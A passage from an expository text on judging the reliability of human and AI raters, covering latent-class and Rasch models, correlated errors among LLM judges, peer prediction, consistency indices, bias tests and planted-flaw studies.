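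4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a critique with a 70% chance of being relevant counts as 0.7 of a relevant critique. Stop when the numbers settle.

Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but Parisi and colleagues note that it can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall. Starting from a bad majority vote can cause this.

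*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 3 in which one rater's label is chosen over the majority's. Every item belongs to category X or category Y, and 20% belong to X. Two raters label an item X, and a third labels it Y.

| Rater's label | Chance of that label if the truth is X | Chance of that label if the truth is Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
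| First rater: X | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second rater: X | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third rater: Y | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For X, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For Y, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. After rescaling so the two probabilities sum to 1, X, the majority's answer, has a probability of only 11%. This is partly because Y is more common, but X would still have a probability of only 34% if both categories were equally common.

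The tables also let the model use labels from biased raters. If a teacher passes nearly every essay, a pass from her is weak evidence of quality, but a fail is strong evidence that the essay is poor. A rater who chooses labels without regard to the item has no effect on the result. Even a rater who is always wrong is useful, as long as there are few such raters, because the model reverses their labels.

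Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 raters per item. It assigned most items a label with high confidence, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The labels cost less than half as much as those produced by the conventional approach. But the confidence is the model's own estimate, and it is justified only if the raters err independently.

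### When raters share a mistake

Suppose raters 2 and 3 both skip footnotes, and some critiques are relevant only because of a footnote. The three raters' accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but raters 2 and 3 are now both wrong about 10% of the critiques instead of 6%. This raises their average product from 0.24 to 0.40. The formula then gives:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
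| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Rater 1, the best rater, loses first place because two colleagues make the same mistake on an extra four critiques in every hundred. When those two outvote rater 1, rater 1 is right 60% of the time, but someone who weighted the votes by the estimated accuracies would be 85% confident that rater 1 was wrong.

The three products don't reveal the problem, since they fit the wrong accuracies perfectly. A fourth rater helps, because there are then six products and only four skills to estimate. Suppose rater 4 has an accuracy of 0.75 and shares no mistakes with anyone. The six products won't fit any set of four skills, so an assessor can tell that some raters share mistakes. But if half the critiques are relevant, each pattern of labels is just as common in a different situation, where raters 1 and 4 share mistakes and the four accuracies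 are 0.81, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.69. More ratings from these four people can't settle which situation is real. The assessor needs outside information, such as trusted labels for some of the critiques.

A well-informed minority is in the same position as rater 1. If five of seven raters tend to miss the places where an argument answers its critics, the two who notice them will look inaccurate. Dawid and Skene's model can give more weight to a dissenter whose record on other items is good, but that record will look bad if the majority made the same mistake on those items.

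The model also assumes that each item has a true label. If four philosophers think a critique must give a worked-out objection and three think it only needs to name the right problem, the model will probably treat the larger group's ratings as correct and the smaller group's as errors. So a high estimated error rate is a reason to look at a rater's work, but it isn't evidence of unfairness on its own.

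### AI judges that err alike

Researchers often measure how far AI judges share mistakes by the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth roughly this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's nine judges, ρ was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. A panel with the same correlation could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes, however many judges it had. Li, Yu and Li (2026) confirmed this limit in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, where 32 judges on the same kinds of items were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes.

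Defensible readings may account for some of the shared errors on these items, but they can't account for all of them, because Kohli found almost the same number, 2.0, on a test in which every question has a fixed right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also used questions with an answer key, and when models got one of its multiple-choice questions wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions some model had the right answer but the majority vote was wrong.

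More accurate judges do not make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91% to 93% of items in one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency among hundreds of models. In one case, two models from different companies with no known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

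Dawid and Skene's model does little to correct such a panel's errors. On Kohli's main dataset, it labeled 70.7% of items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the vote, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some of the correlation could come from difficulty, since raters can all get hard items wrong even if none of them has a blind spot. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's model that estimates each item's difficulty along with each rater's ability. But difficulty doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

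*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the shared errors directly by adding a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. This beat the classical methods on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. The paper also constructs a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence gives almost all the probability to the wrong label, even though it uses each judge's exact error rates. Modeling shared errors seems worthwhile, but the four-rater example shows why it can't always work without trusted labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends collecting a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share. Those labels can also be used to correct for a judge's known error rates.

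Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3%, despite being equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

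### Estimating severity

Dawid and Skene's model suits labels such as "relevant" and "irrelevant". For scores, a common problem is that some raters are stricter than others. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which education researchers have long used for exams, estimates each rater's severity along with the quality of each item. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

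Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the item's quality, and α is the rater's severity. If raters score several criteria, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated. For example, originality may be harder to achieve than clarity. τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

If θ − δ − τₖ is 1 for an essay, a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 has log odds of 0.5, and so a 62% chance of choosing the higher of the two scores. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance. Once researchers have estimated the severities, they can adjust the scores for them and compare essays that different people marked.

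Comparing raters' strictness requires overlapping assignments. If one teacher marks only the morning class and another marks only the afternoon class, a gap of ten points could mean the second teacher is stricter or the afternoon essays are worse. The two teachers need to mark some of the same essays, or each needs to share some essays with a third teacher. Overlap shows only who is stricter than whom. If all the teachers are too strict, you can't tell from their scores, so someone has to supply essays with trusted scores to set the scale.

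In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI judges each scored all 977 essays in a sample three times. The essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Correlations with the human scores would not have revealed this gap, because they were similar for all the judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. On English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

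Severity also changed in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model, with the average score shifting by as much as 133 points. A school that updated its AI judge halfway through the year could mistake the shift for a change in its students' writing. Adjusting the scores to match human ones on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove, but each judge's scores still differed in their own way from the human scores on particular essays.

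AI judges can be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was more lenient than the human raters, while an older machine-learning system was stricter. Researchers have also estimated how strict or lenient people were when they rated peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference.

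The Rasch model can also show that a scale isn't working. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. Each step up a five-point answer scale should be harder to reach than the one before, so the τₖ should increase. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the τₖ were in no consistent order. Agreement statistics did not reveal the problem, as Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was a respectable 0.76.

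The model assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with everyone. If a referee is harsh to strangers and generous to friends, their average severity describes their treatment of neither group, and subtracting it would leave the favouritism in place. Researchers look for such favouritism by estimating severity separately for different groups of items.

### Splitting the variation in scores

*Generalizability theory*, another method from education research, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In the simplest case, it starts from the same breakdown as the intraclass correlation but splits the leftover error in two:

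score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + (item × rater) effect + noise

The rater effect is a rater's severity, and the item × rater effect, or *interaction*, is a particular rater's reaction to a particular item. If one philosopher scores two critiques 0.2 and 0.4 and another scores them 0.4 and 0.2, their averages are the same, so their disagreement is all interaction or noise.

Suppose items account for 50% of the variation, raters for 20%, and interaction and noise for 30%. If one rater scores everything, the reliability of a ranking is 50 / (50 + 30), or 0.63. If each item has a different rater, it falls to 50 / (50 + 20 + 30), or 0.50, because differences in rater severity then affect the ranking too. With three raters per item, the rater, interaction and noise terms shrink to a third, and the two figures rise to 0.83 and 0.75. Before collecting the data, researchers can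 use such calculations to decide whether to pay for more raters.

In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, differences in severity between AI judges made up 16.7% of the variation, more than any source except the essays themselves. Larger designs have more sources of variation to separate. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human and seven AI raters scored 30 students on more than one writing task, which gives seven sources: students, tasks, raters and every combination of them.

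These methods also need overlap, and separating interaction from noise requires repeated ratings. If a judge scores an essay only once, a surprising score could be a stable opinion or a fluke. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses AI judges to compare AI systems, therefore has each judge score everything three times. The paper also explains why a larger test doesn't remove favouritism: a judge that favours one system's style will favour it just as much on the added questions. Adding judges would help, provided they don't all favour the same style.

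Interaction isn't the same as error, because a philosopher who consistently rates rights-based critiques higher than her colleagues do adds to it whether she is biased or has understood something they haven't.

### Asking raters to predict other raters

All the methods above need many items from each rater. Other methods use economic theory to learn more from a single item, either by rewarding honest answers or by asking each rater to predict how the others will answer.

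*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced *peer prediction*, which treats each rater's report as evidence about what another rater will say. Suppose half of all critiques are strong, and each rater judges them correctly 80% of the time. If one rater thinks a critique is strong, there is a 68% chance that another will too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the first thinks it is weak, the chance that the other thinks it is strong is 32%. The organiser turns each report into one of these forecasts and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy, for instance by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report. If the other rater is honest, a rater who thinks the critique is weak can expect a score of −0.63 for saying so and −0.90 for calling it strong, and so does better by being honest.

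But if everyone says "strong" without reading anything, everyone scores −0.39, which is higher than they would score by rating honestly. A rater who spots a flaw that the others will surely miss also scores higher by hiding it. The organiser has to know the probabilities in advance, too.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Raters earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds a critique weak will expect more people to say "weak" than the rest of the group expects, and so will see "weak" as the answer most likely to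 be more common than predicted.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same surprise to choose an answer, the *surprisingly popular* one, which gets more votes than people predicted. In the main example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore loses the vote but gets more votes than predicted.

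The same can happen with a critique. Suppose seven of ten philosophers say it succeeds, and three say it fails because they noticed a paragraph that answers it. The seven predict that 90% of the group will say it succeeds. The three know how easy the paragraph is to miss, and predict 70%. The average prediction is (7 × 90% + 3 × 70%) / 10 = 84%, but only 70% say it succeeds. "It fails" gets 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 16%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

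Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most of the general-knowledge predictions were close to an even split, which left the rule little room to differ from the majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, the rule made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

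The artworks show how the surprisingly popular rule helps an informed minority. Expensive works are rare, so professionals hesitate to call any particular work expensive. The average professional put a $100,000 work above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

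The proof that the rule works assumes that raters reason well about what others would say, and it guarantees only the best answer given the evidence they have. If nobody on the panel noticed the decisive paragraph, there is no informed minority for the rule to identify. A rater who wants an answer to win can cheat by predicting that few people will choose it, although Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this. The rule also needs a reasonably large panel, because with three or four raters one person's vote or prediction can change the result.

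A more serious worry for philosophy is that people can expect to be outnumbered without knowing anything special. Suppose the three dissenters hold an unusual moral theory on which no appeal to free choice can succeed. They know that few people share it, so they predict that 70% will say the critique succeeds. The other seven have never heard of the theory and predict 90%. The numbers are the same as before, so the rule again favours the three, although they noticed nothing that the others missed.

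## Controlled tests: repeated items, irrelevant changes and planted flaws

All the methods so far judge a rater by comparison with other raters. An assessor can also test a rater alone by controlling what the rater sees. For example, the assessor could give the rater the same critique twice, change the author's name on it, or add a serious mistake to it. A second reading or a new name shouldn't change the score, and the mistake should lower it. The assessor can know this without knowing what score the critique deserves.

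### The same item twice

If a philosopher gives the same critique 0.2 in March and 0.8 in April, at least one of those scores is wrong, unless almost any score is defensible. Testing people this way is awkward because they may remember the critique and repeat their earlier score. This is less of a problem with wine, which is easier to disguise.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

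Some of the consistent judges may just have been lucky. If no medal, bronze, silver and gold were equally likely, a judge who scored at random would still put three identical samples in the same group 6% of the time. Medal groups are a crude measure, because a one-point change that crosses a boundary counts as a failure and a larger change within a group doesn't. *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) used weighted kappa instead, and suggested that an expert should reach 0.7 when their repeated ratings are compared. Fewer than 30% of the judges in that study or in a similar one would have met that standard.

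A rater who is consistent on one kind of item may not be consistent on another. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, members of a wine economists' association tasted one Sauvignon Blanc and one Pinotage three times each, and other Sauvignon Blancs and Pinotages once each. Tasters who were reliable on the repeated Sauvignon Blanc were mostly reliable on the other Sauvignon Blancs, but this pattern barely held for Pinotage.

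AI judges are easier to test because they don't remember earlier runs. In *Rating Roulette*, three freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 each judged the same items three times, with identical instructions. One task was to decide whether a summary was faithful to its source, and another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy against human labels on the summary task.

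| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, chats | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the chat comparisons. If two AI systems are close in quality, two developers who each run the judge once could easily pick different winners.

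Judges vary like this because language models choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn the randomness off, and the judge will then usually repeat itself. *Rating Roulette* warns that this makes judges less accurate, but the drops in the table are no bigger than the usual differences between runs. A better objection is that a judge that wavers between 0.3 and 0.6 will now always give just one of those scores, and nobody will see that it could as easily have given the other. Developers can instead leave the randomness on and take the majority answer from several runs, which raised accuracy for all three judges.

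Ratings can be highly consistent without being valid, although low consistency does limit validity, just as noisy reference ratings limit agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models from 2024 score each of 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

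Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the scores from any two people correlated at 0.967 on average. LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. It scored answers 23 points too high on average, and its mathematics scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Current models would surely do better on such questions, but they could still be consistent and wrong on harder ones.

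Some developers assume that AI judges are consistent without testing them. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of recorded customer-service calls. They argue that an AI judge is inherently more consistent than people because it doesn't get tired or have moods. Their evidence about people is that the three human raters' average scores differed by more than a point on a five-point scale for some questions. This shows that some raters were more severe than others, but each could still have been perfectly consistent. The AI judge also ran with its randomness on, so the results in *Rating Roulette* are a reason to check its consistency.

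### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

A rater who scores everything 0.5 will pass any test of consistency. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, or CWS, deals with this by also requiring the rater to tell items apart:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The calculation requires the rater to score several items at least twice each. Inconsistency is the variance of the scores given to the same item, averaged across items. Discrimination is the variance of the items' average scores, multiplied by the number of times each item was scored.

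Suppose four raters each score a weak critique, a middling one and a strong one twice:

| Rater | Weak | Middling | Strong | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 25 |
| B | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
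| D | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 25 |

Rater A's averages are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.0625. Multiplying that by the two repeats gives a discrimination of 0.125. The two scores in each pair differ by 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.005, so the index is 0.125 / 0.005 = 25. Rater B has the same averages but is much less steady. Rater C is as steady as A but barely distinguishes the critiques. A rater who ignores the items typically has an index of 1.

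Rater D rewards length, and the weak critique is the longest. D's scores are A's in reverse order, but D's index is also 25. The calculation uses only how far apart the scores are, so it can't show whether a rater distinguishes critiques by quality or by something irrelevant.

If the index measures expertise, real experts should score well on it. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* proposes it for fields without an answer key and illustrates it by reanalysing three earlier studies of experts. Tasks with right answers provide a stronger test. When twelve experienced golfers putted at targets from several distances, the index ranked them in roughly the order of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.68, using only how far each ball rolled and not where the target was. For students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was about 0.5. However, a golfer's closeness to the group's average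 shot was a better guide to accuracy than the index, with a correlation of 0.89. Consensus works well when everyone is aiming at the same visible target, but philosophers rarely have one.

The index did worse with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. This is probably because anyone can consistently rate storms as riskier than clear skies, though the geography students may instead have known a lot about weather. If the items differ in an obvious way, people can score well on the index without expertise.

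The choice of items also affects the index. Adding a very bad critique and a very good one would raise nearly everyone's discrimination, so the index can only compare raters who scored the same items. An AI judge that gives each item the same score every time has an inconsistency of zero, so its index is infinite if it gives different items different scores. Tiwari's judges came close to this, yet they were mostly wrong. An assessor can make the test harder by rewording each item without changing its meaning, so that the judge has to recognise the same argument in different words.

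### Changing what should not matter

Many changes to an item should not affect its score, such as rewording it, putting a different name on it, moving it to another place in the pile or padding it with empty sentences. The rater scores the original and the changed version, and any consistent difference between the scores is a bias.

#### What people hear in advance

People's opinions of an AI system depend partly on what they hear about it before using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, everyone read a page introducing a model from the same company. A third read about the model they would actually use, a third about a better one and a third about a worse one. They then used the model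 to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who had read about a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read about a worse one rated it at 4.79, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap was smaller for usefulness and ease of use, with averages of 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the three tasks, both groups revised their opinions in the right direction, but the gap did not close.

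This is striking because the people who expected too much were mostly using the weakest models, and the people who expected too little were mostly using the strongest, since nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst. If ratings had followed the quality of the models, the second group should have given the higher ratings after use. But the researchers statistically tested only the gap before use and the size of each person's change, so the gap that remained is less certain.

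Morabito and colleagues also compared the ratings with the quality of people's work. Better models led to better work, but the description had no detectable effect. Changes in people's opinions of the model were almost unrelated to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence) but strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

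The researchers' conclusion that users rate "the pitch, not the product" goes too far. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters correlated with each other. With such a noisy measure of quality, even a real relationship would look weak. Asking whether a model exceeded your expectations is also close to asking whether your opinion of it rose, so a strong relationship between the two isn't surprising. The random assignment of descriptions is better evidence. It shows that the pitch matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the product.

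Hiding the model's name is only a partial remedy if users recognise the model by its style, as Morabito and colleagues point out.

#### Authorship

Researchers can test an AI judge the same way, by having it score one answer under several names. Morabito and colleagues consider it an open question whether naming the model behind an answer changes an AI judge's scores the way their descriptions changed people's scores.

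Changing the name on an answer is not enough to test whether a judge favours its own answers, because it may prefer its own style without knowing whose it is. But if it gives its own answers higher scores, they may really be better. An assessor therefore needs separate ratings of the same answers for comparison. Suppose an AI judge gives its own answers 0.70 on average and a rival's 0.60, while a panel of people gives them 0.62 and 0.60. The gap is 0.10 in the judge's scores and 0.02 in the panel's, so the judge seems to favour itself by 0.08. This estimate depends on the panel being neutral. If the panel marks down the judge's answers for a habit that is actually a strength, an unbiased judge will appear to favour itself.

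Correlations can't replace this comparison. In the expectations study, GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.48 for work made with Claude models, but only 0.18 for work made with OpenAI models. The lower correlation is a reason to distrust GPT-5's scores for the OpenAI work, but it isn't evidence of favouritism, because adding a fixed bonus to everything from an OpenAI model would have changed neither correlation.

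#### Order

Many AI judges choose the better of two answers, and the order in which they read them may affect the choice. To test this, an assessor shows each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, half of which have the better answer from each of two equally good systems:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same answer both times | 70 |
| Whichever answer came first | 24 |
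| Whichever answer came second | 6 |

If a developer always puts their own system's answers first, the system will win 59 of the 100 pairs even if it is no better than its rival. It will win 35 of the 70 steady pairs and all 24 of the pairs where the judge prefers the first answer.

The judge's verdict changed on 30 pairs, but this overstates its bias. Some verdicts would have changed even if the judge had read the pair again in the same order, as Qwen 3's often did in *Rating Roulette*. Random changes should favour the first and second positions equally, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the 24 changes that favoured one position and the 6 that favoured the other. Repeating each order several times would separate bias from random variation more clearly. Developers can also cancel out the bias by using both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie, although the judge then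 picks no winner in those pairs.

#### Length

Researchers sometimes check for length bias by correlating scores with length. Tiwari found little sign of it. LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated with length at 0.09 and Qwen2.5-7B's at −0.11. Controlling for length only changed LLaMA's correlation with the human scores from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364.

This kind of check can suggest a bias that isn't there or miss one that is. Longer answers may be better because they contain more, and the people in Tiwari's study also gave them slightly higher scores. A judge could also favour padding without the check showing it, because the long answers in the sample happen to be bad. The answers were also very short, with a median of 77 characters, so the results are weak evidence about essays. An experiment avoids these problems by lengthening an item without adding any substance, as a randomised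 trial did with peer reviews.

A judge that ignores the content will pass all of these tests, so an assessor should also change something that ought to affect the score, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims.

### Planting a flaw

Medical journals were testing human reviewers with planted flaws in the 1990s. In a study published in 1998, Callaham followed 395 peer reviewers at one journal for three and a half years. Editors rated each of their 4,161 reviews from 1 to 5. The researchers also sent 124 of the reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws, to count how many each reviewer reported.

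The editors' ratings predicted reasonably well which reviewers would find the flaws. A reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. The true relationship is probably stronger, because a single manuscript is a rough test of ability and some reviewers' averages came from only a few reviews.

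Callaham also tried two measures that need no extra work from editors: how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the recommendation matched the journal's final decision. Neither was much use for predicting the editors' ratings or the number of flaws found. Reviewers who usually agreed with the final decision were not noticeably better at finding flaws, which is more evidence that agreement is a poor measure of skill.

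Counting flaws isn't entirely objective. If a reviewer writes that "the statistics need work", someone has to decide whether that covers a particular planted error. In a later experiment at another journal, two researchers counted the errors without knowing who had written each review. A reviewer can also find more flaws by complaining about everything, so the assessor should include sound manuscripts as well, or at least check how many complaints are justified.

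Planted errors are useful for testing whether training works, because the assessor can plant similar ones before and after it. A self-taught training package slightly improved peer reviewers' ability to spot errors, but the improvement had disappeared six months later.

#### Damaged recordings

Sayyad and colleagues tested whether an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three human raters could catch planted flaws. They damaged ten good recordings of customer-service calls in six ways each, such as adding noise, inserting silence or distorting the loudest parts ("clipping"). The AI and the humans scored the recordings on eight qualities, including audio clarity and natural-sounding speech, and the researchers averaged the three humans' scores. A flaw counted as caught if the score was at least one point lower than for the undamaged recording.

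Six kinds of damage and eight qualities make 48 combinations. The AI judge caught significantly more flaws in four of them, the humans did in three, and the other 41 showed no significant difference. This doesn't show that the AI judge and the humans did equally well, because no combination had more than eight recordings, so only very large differences could have been significant. Under a stricter test that accounts for both having scored the same recordings, only two of the seven differences remained significant.

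Clipping lowered the humans' audio clarity scores on all eight recordings. The AI judge didn't lower its clarity score on any of them, but it marked down the naturalness of the speech on four, which the humans never did. It apparently treated the distortion as a flaw in the speaker's voice. A company that used only the AI judge's clarity score would miss bad audio, and one that used its naturalness score might try to fix a voice that was fine.

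The AI judge's extra catches may therefore be mistakes. Adding noise lowered its scores for how well the customer-service agent handled accents, and Sayyad and colleagues count this as a flaw that the AI judge caught and the humans missed. But the agent said exactly the same words in the same way, so a rater who applies that part of the rubric strictly should not change the score. Before planting a flaw, an assessor should write down which scores should fall and which should not change. Otherwise, a judge that lowers every score whenever it notices a problem will seem good at detecting flaws.

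#### Items with a secure rating

An assessor can also mix in a few items whose rating is beyond dispute, rather than damaging existing ones. If the items are critiques, one could reply to a claim that isn't in the original argument, and another could point out a plain contradiction. The rater should not be able to tell which items are the test.

It takes quite a few such items to learn much about a rater. Someone who gets 90% of them right on average has only a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten, so requiring a perfect score is too strict. If the pass mark is eight, this rater will pass 93% of the time, but a rater who averages 70% will still pass 38% of the time. Secure items are therefore better for catching people who click at random than for separating good raters from mediocre ones.

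### Why clear cases say little about contested ones

A planted flaw has to be clear so that the assessor can be sure it is a flaw, but real flaws are often less clear. A reviewer who notices a wrong total may not notice that a study measured the wrong thing, and a judge that detects a misquotation may be bad at weighing equality against free choice.

Across all of Sayyad and colleagues' recordings, including those they had deliberately damaged, pairs of human raters correlated at 0.47 on audio clarity, and the AI judge correlated with the human raters at 0.25. On the ordinary calls alone, the figures were 0.07 and 0.04, so nearly all the agreement came from the added damage. The ordinary calls were mostly clear, which left less to detect, but they are the calls the company wants to rate.

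For critiques, the easy items could even favour the wrong rater. Suppose one philosopher checks every quotation but has poor judgment about what matters in an argument, while another has excellent judgment but skims. The first will do better on planted misquotations. If the assessor therefore trusts the first philosopher's score for the housing critique, they will have chosen a rater for a skill that rating the critique hardly requires. The experts disagreed about whether the original argument had already taken free choice into account. To plant a flaw of that kind, the assessor would first have to decide who was right.

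## Second-order review: experts who rate the ratings

Tests with planted flaws don't cover the items that people argue about. For those, an assessor has to read the item, the rating and the rater's reasons, and decide whether the reasons are sound. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from scientific peer review, where each rater scores a paper and gives several paragraphs of reasons.

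### How to carry out a second-order review

1. Choose an assessor who knows the subject and has no stake in the rating.
2. Have the assessor judge the item before seeing anyone else's rating of it.
3. Split the rater's justification into single claims.
4. Check each claim against the item and the rubric, and score it.
5. Have a second assessor repeat a share of the work without seeing the first assessor's scores.

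Suppose the philosopher who gave the housing critique 0.2 wrote that the argument already accounts for the loss of free choice, that the critic gives no reason to rank choice above equality, and that an objection without a reason deserves a low score. The assessor can check in a minute whether the critic gives a reason, and can consult the rubric on unsupported objections. Deciding whether the argument already accounts for the loss of free choice takes more judgment.

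The choice of assessor matters a lot in technical subjects. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of getting second opinions on 240 skin lesions. Doctors misclassified the fewest lesions when every lesion got a second opinion and all the doctors were specialists in skin pathology, and the most when they were all general pathologists. Even the specialists' second opinions did little to improve diagnosis of the earliest melanomas.

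In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let assessors judge their own expertise by sending each scientist a list of ten papers and asking which ones they felt qualified to assess. One scientist still wrote, about four criticisms of the same paper, that they were not an expert in the analysis but that the criticism seemed reasonable or valid. The form offered only "correct" and "not correct", and a "cannot judge" option would have allowed a more honest answer.

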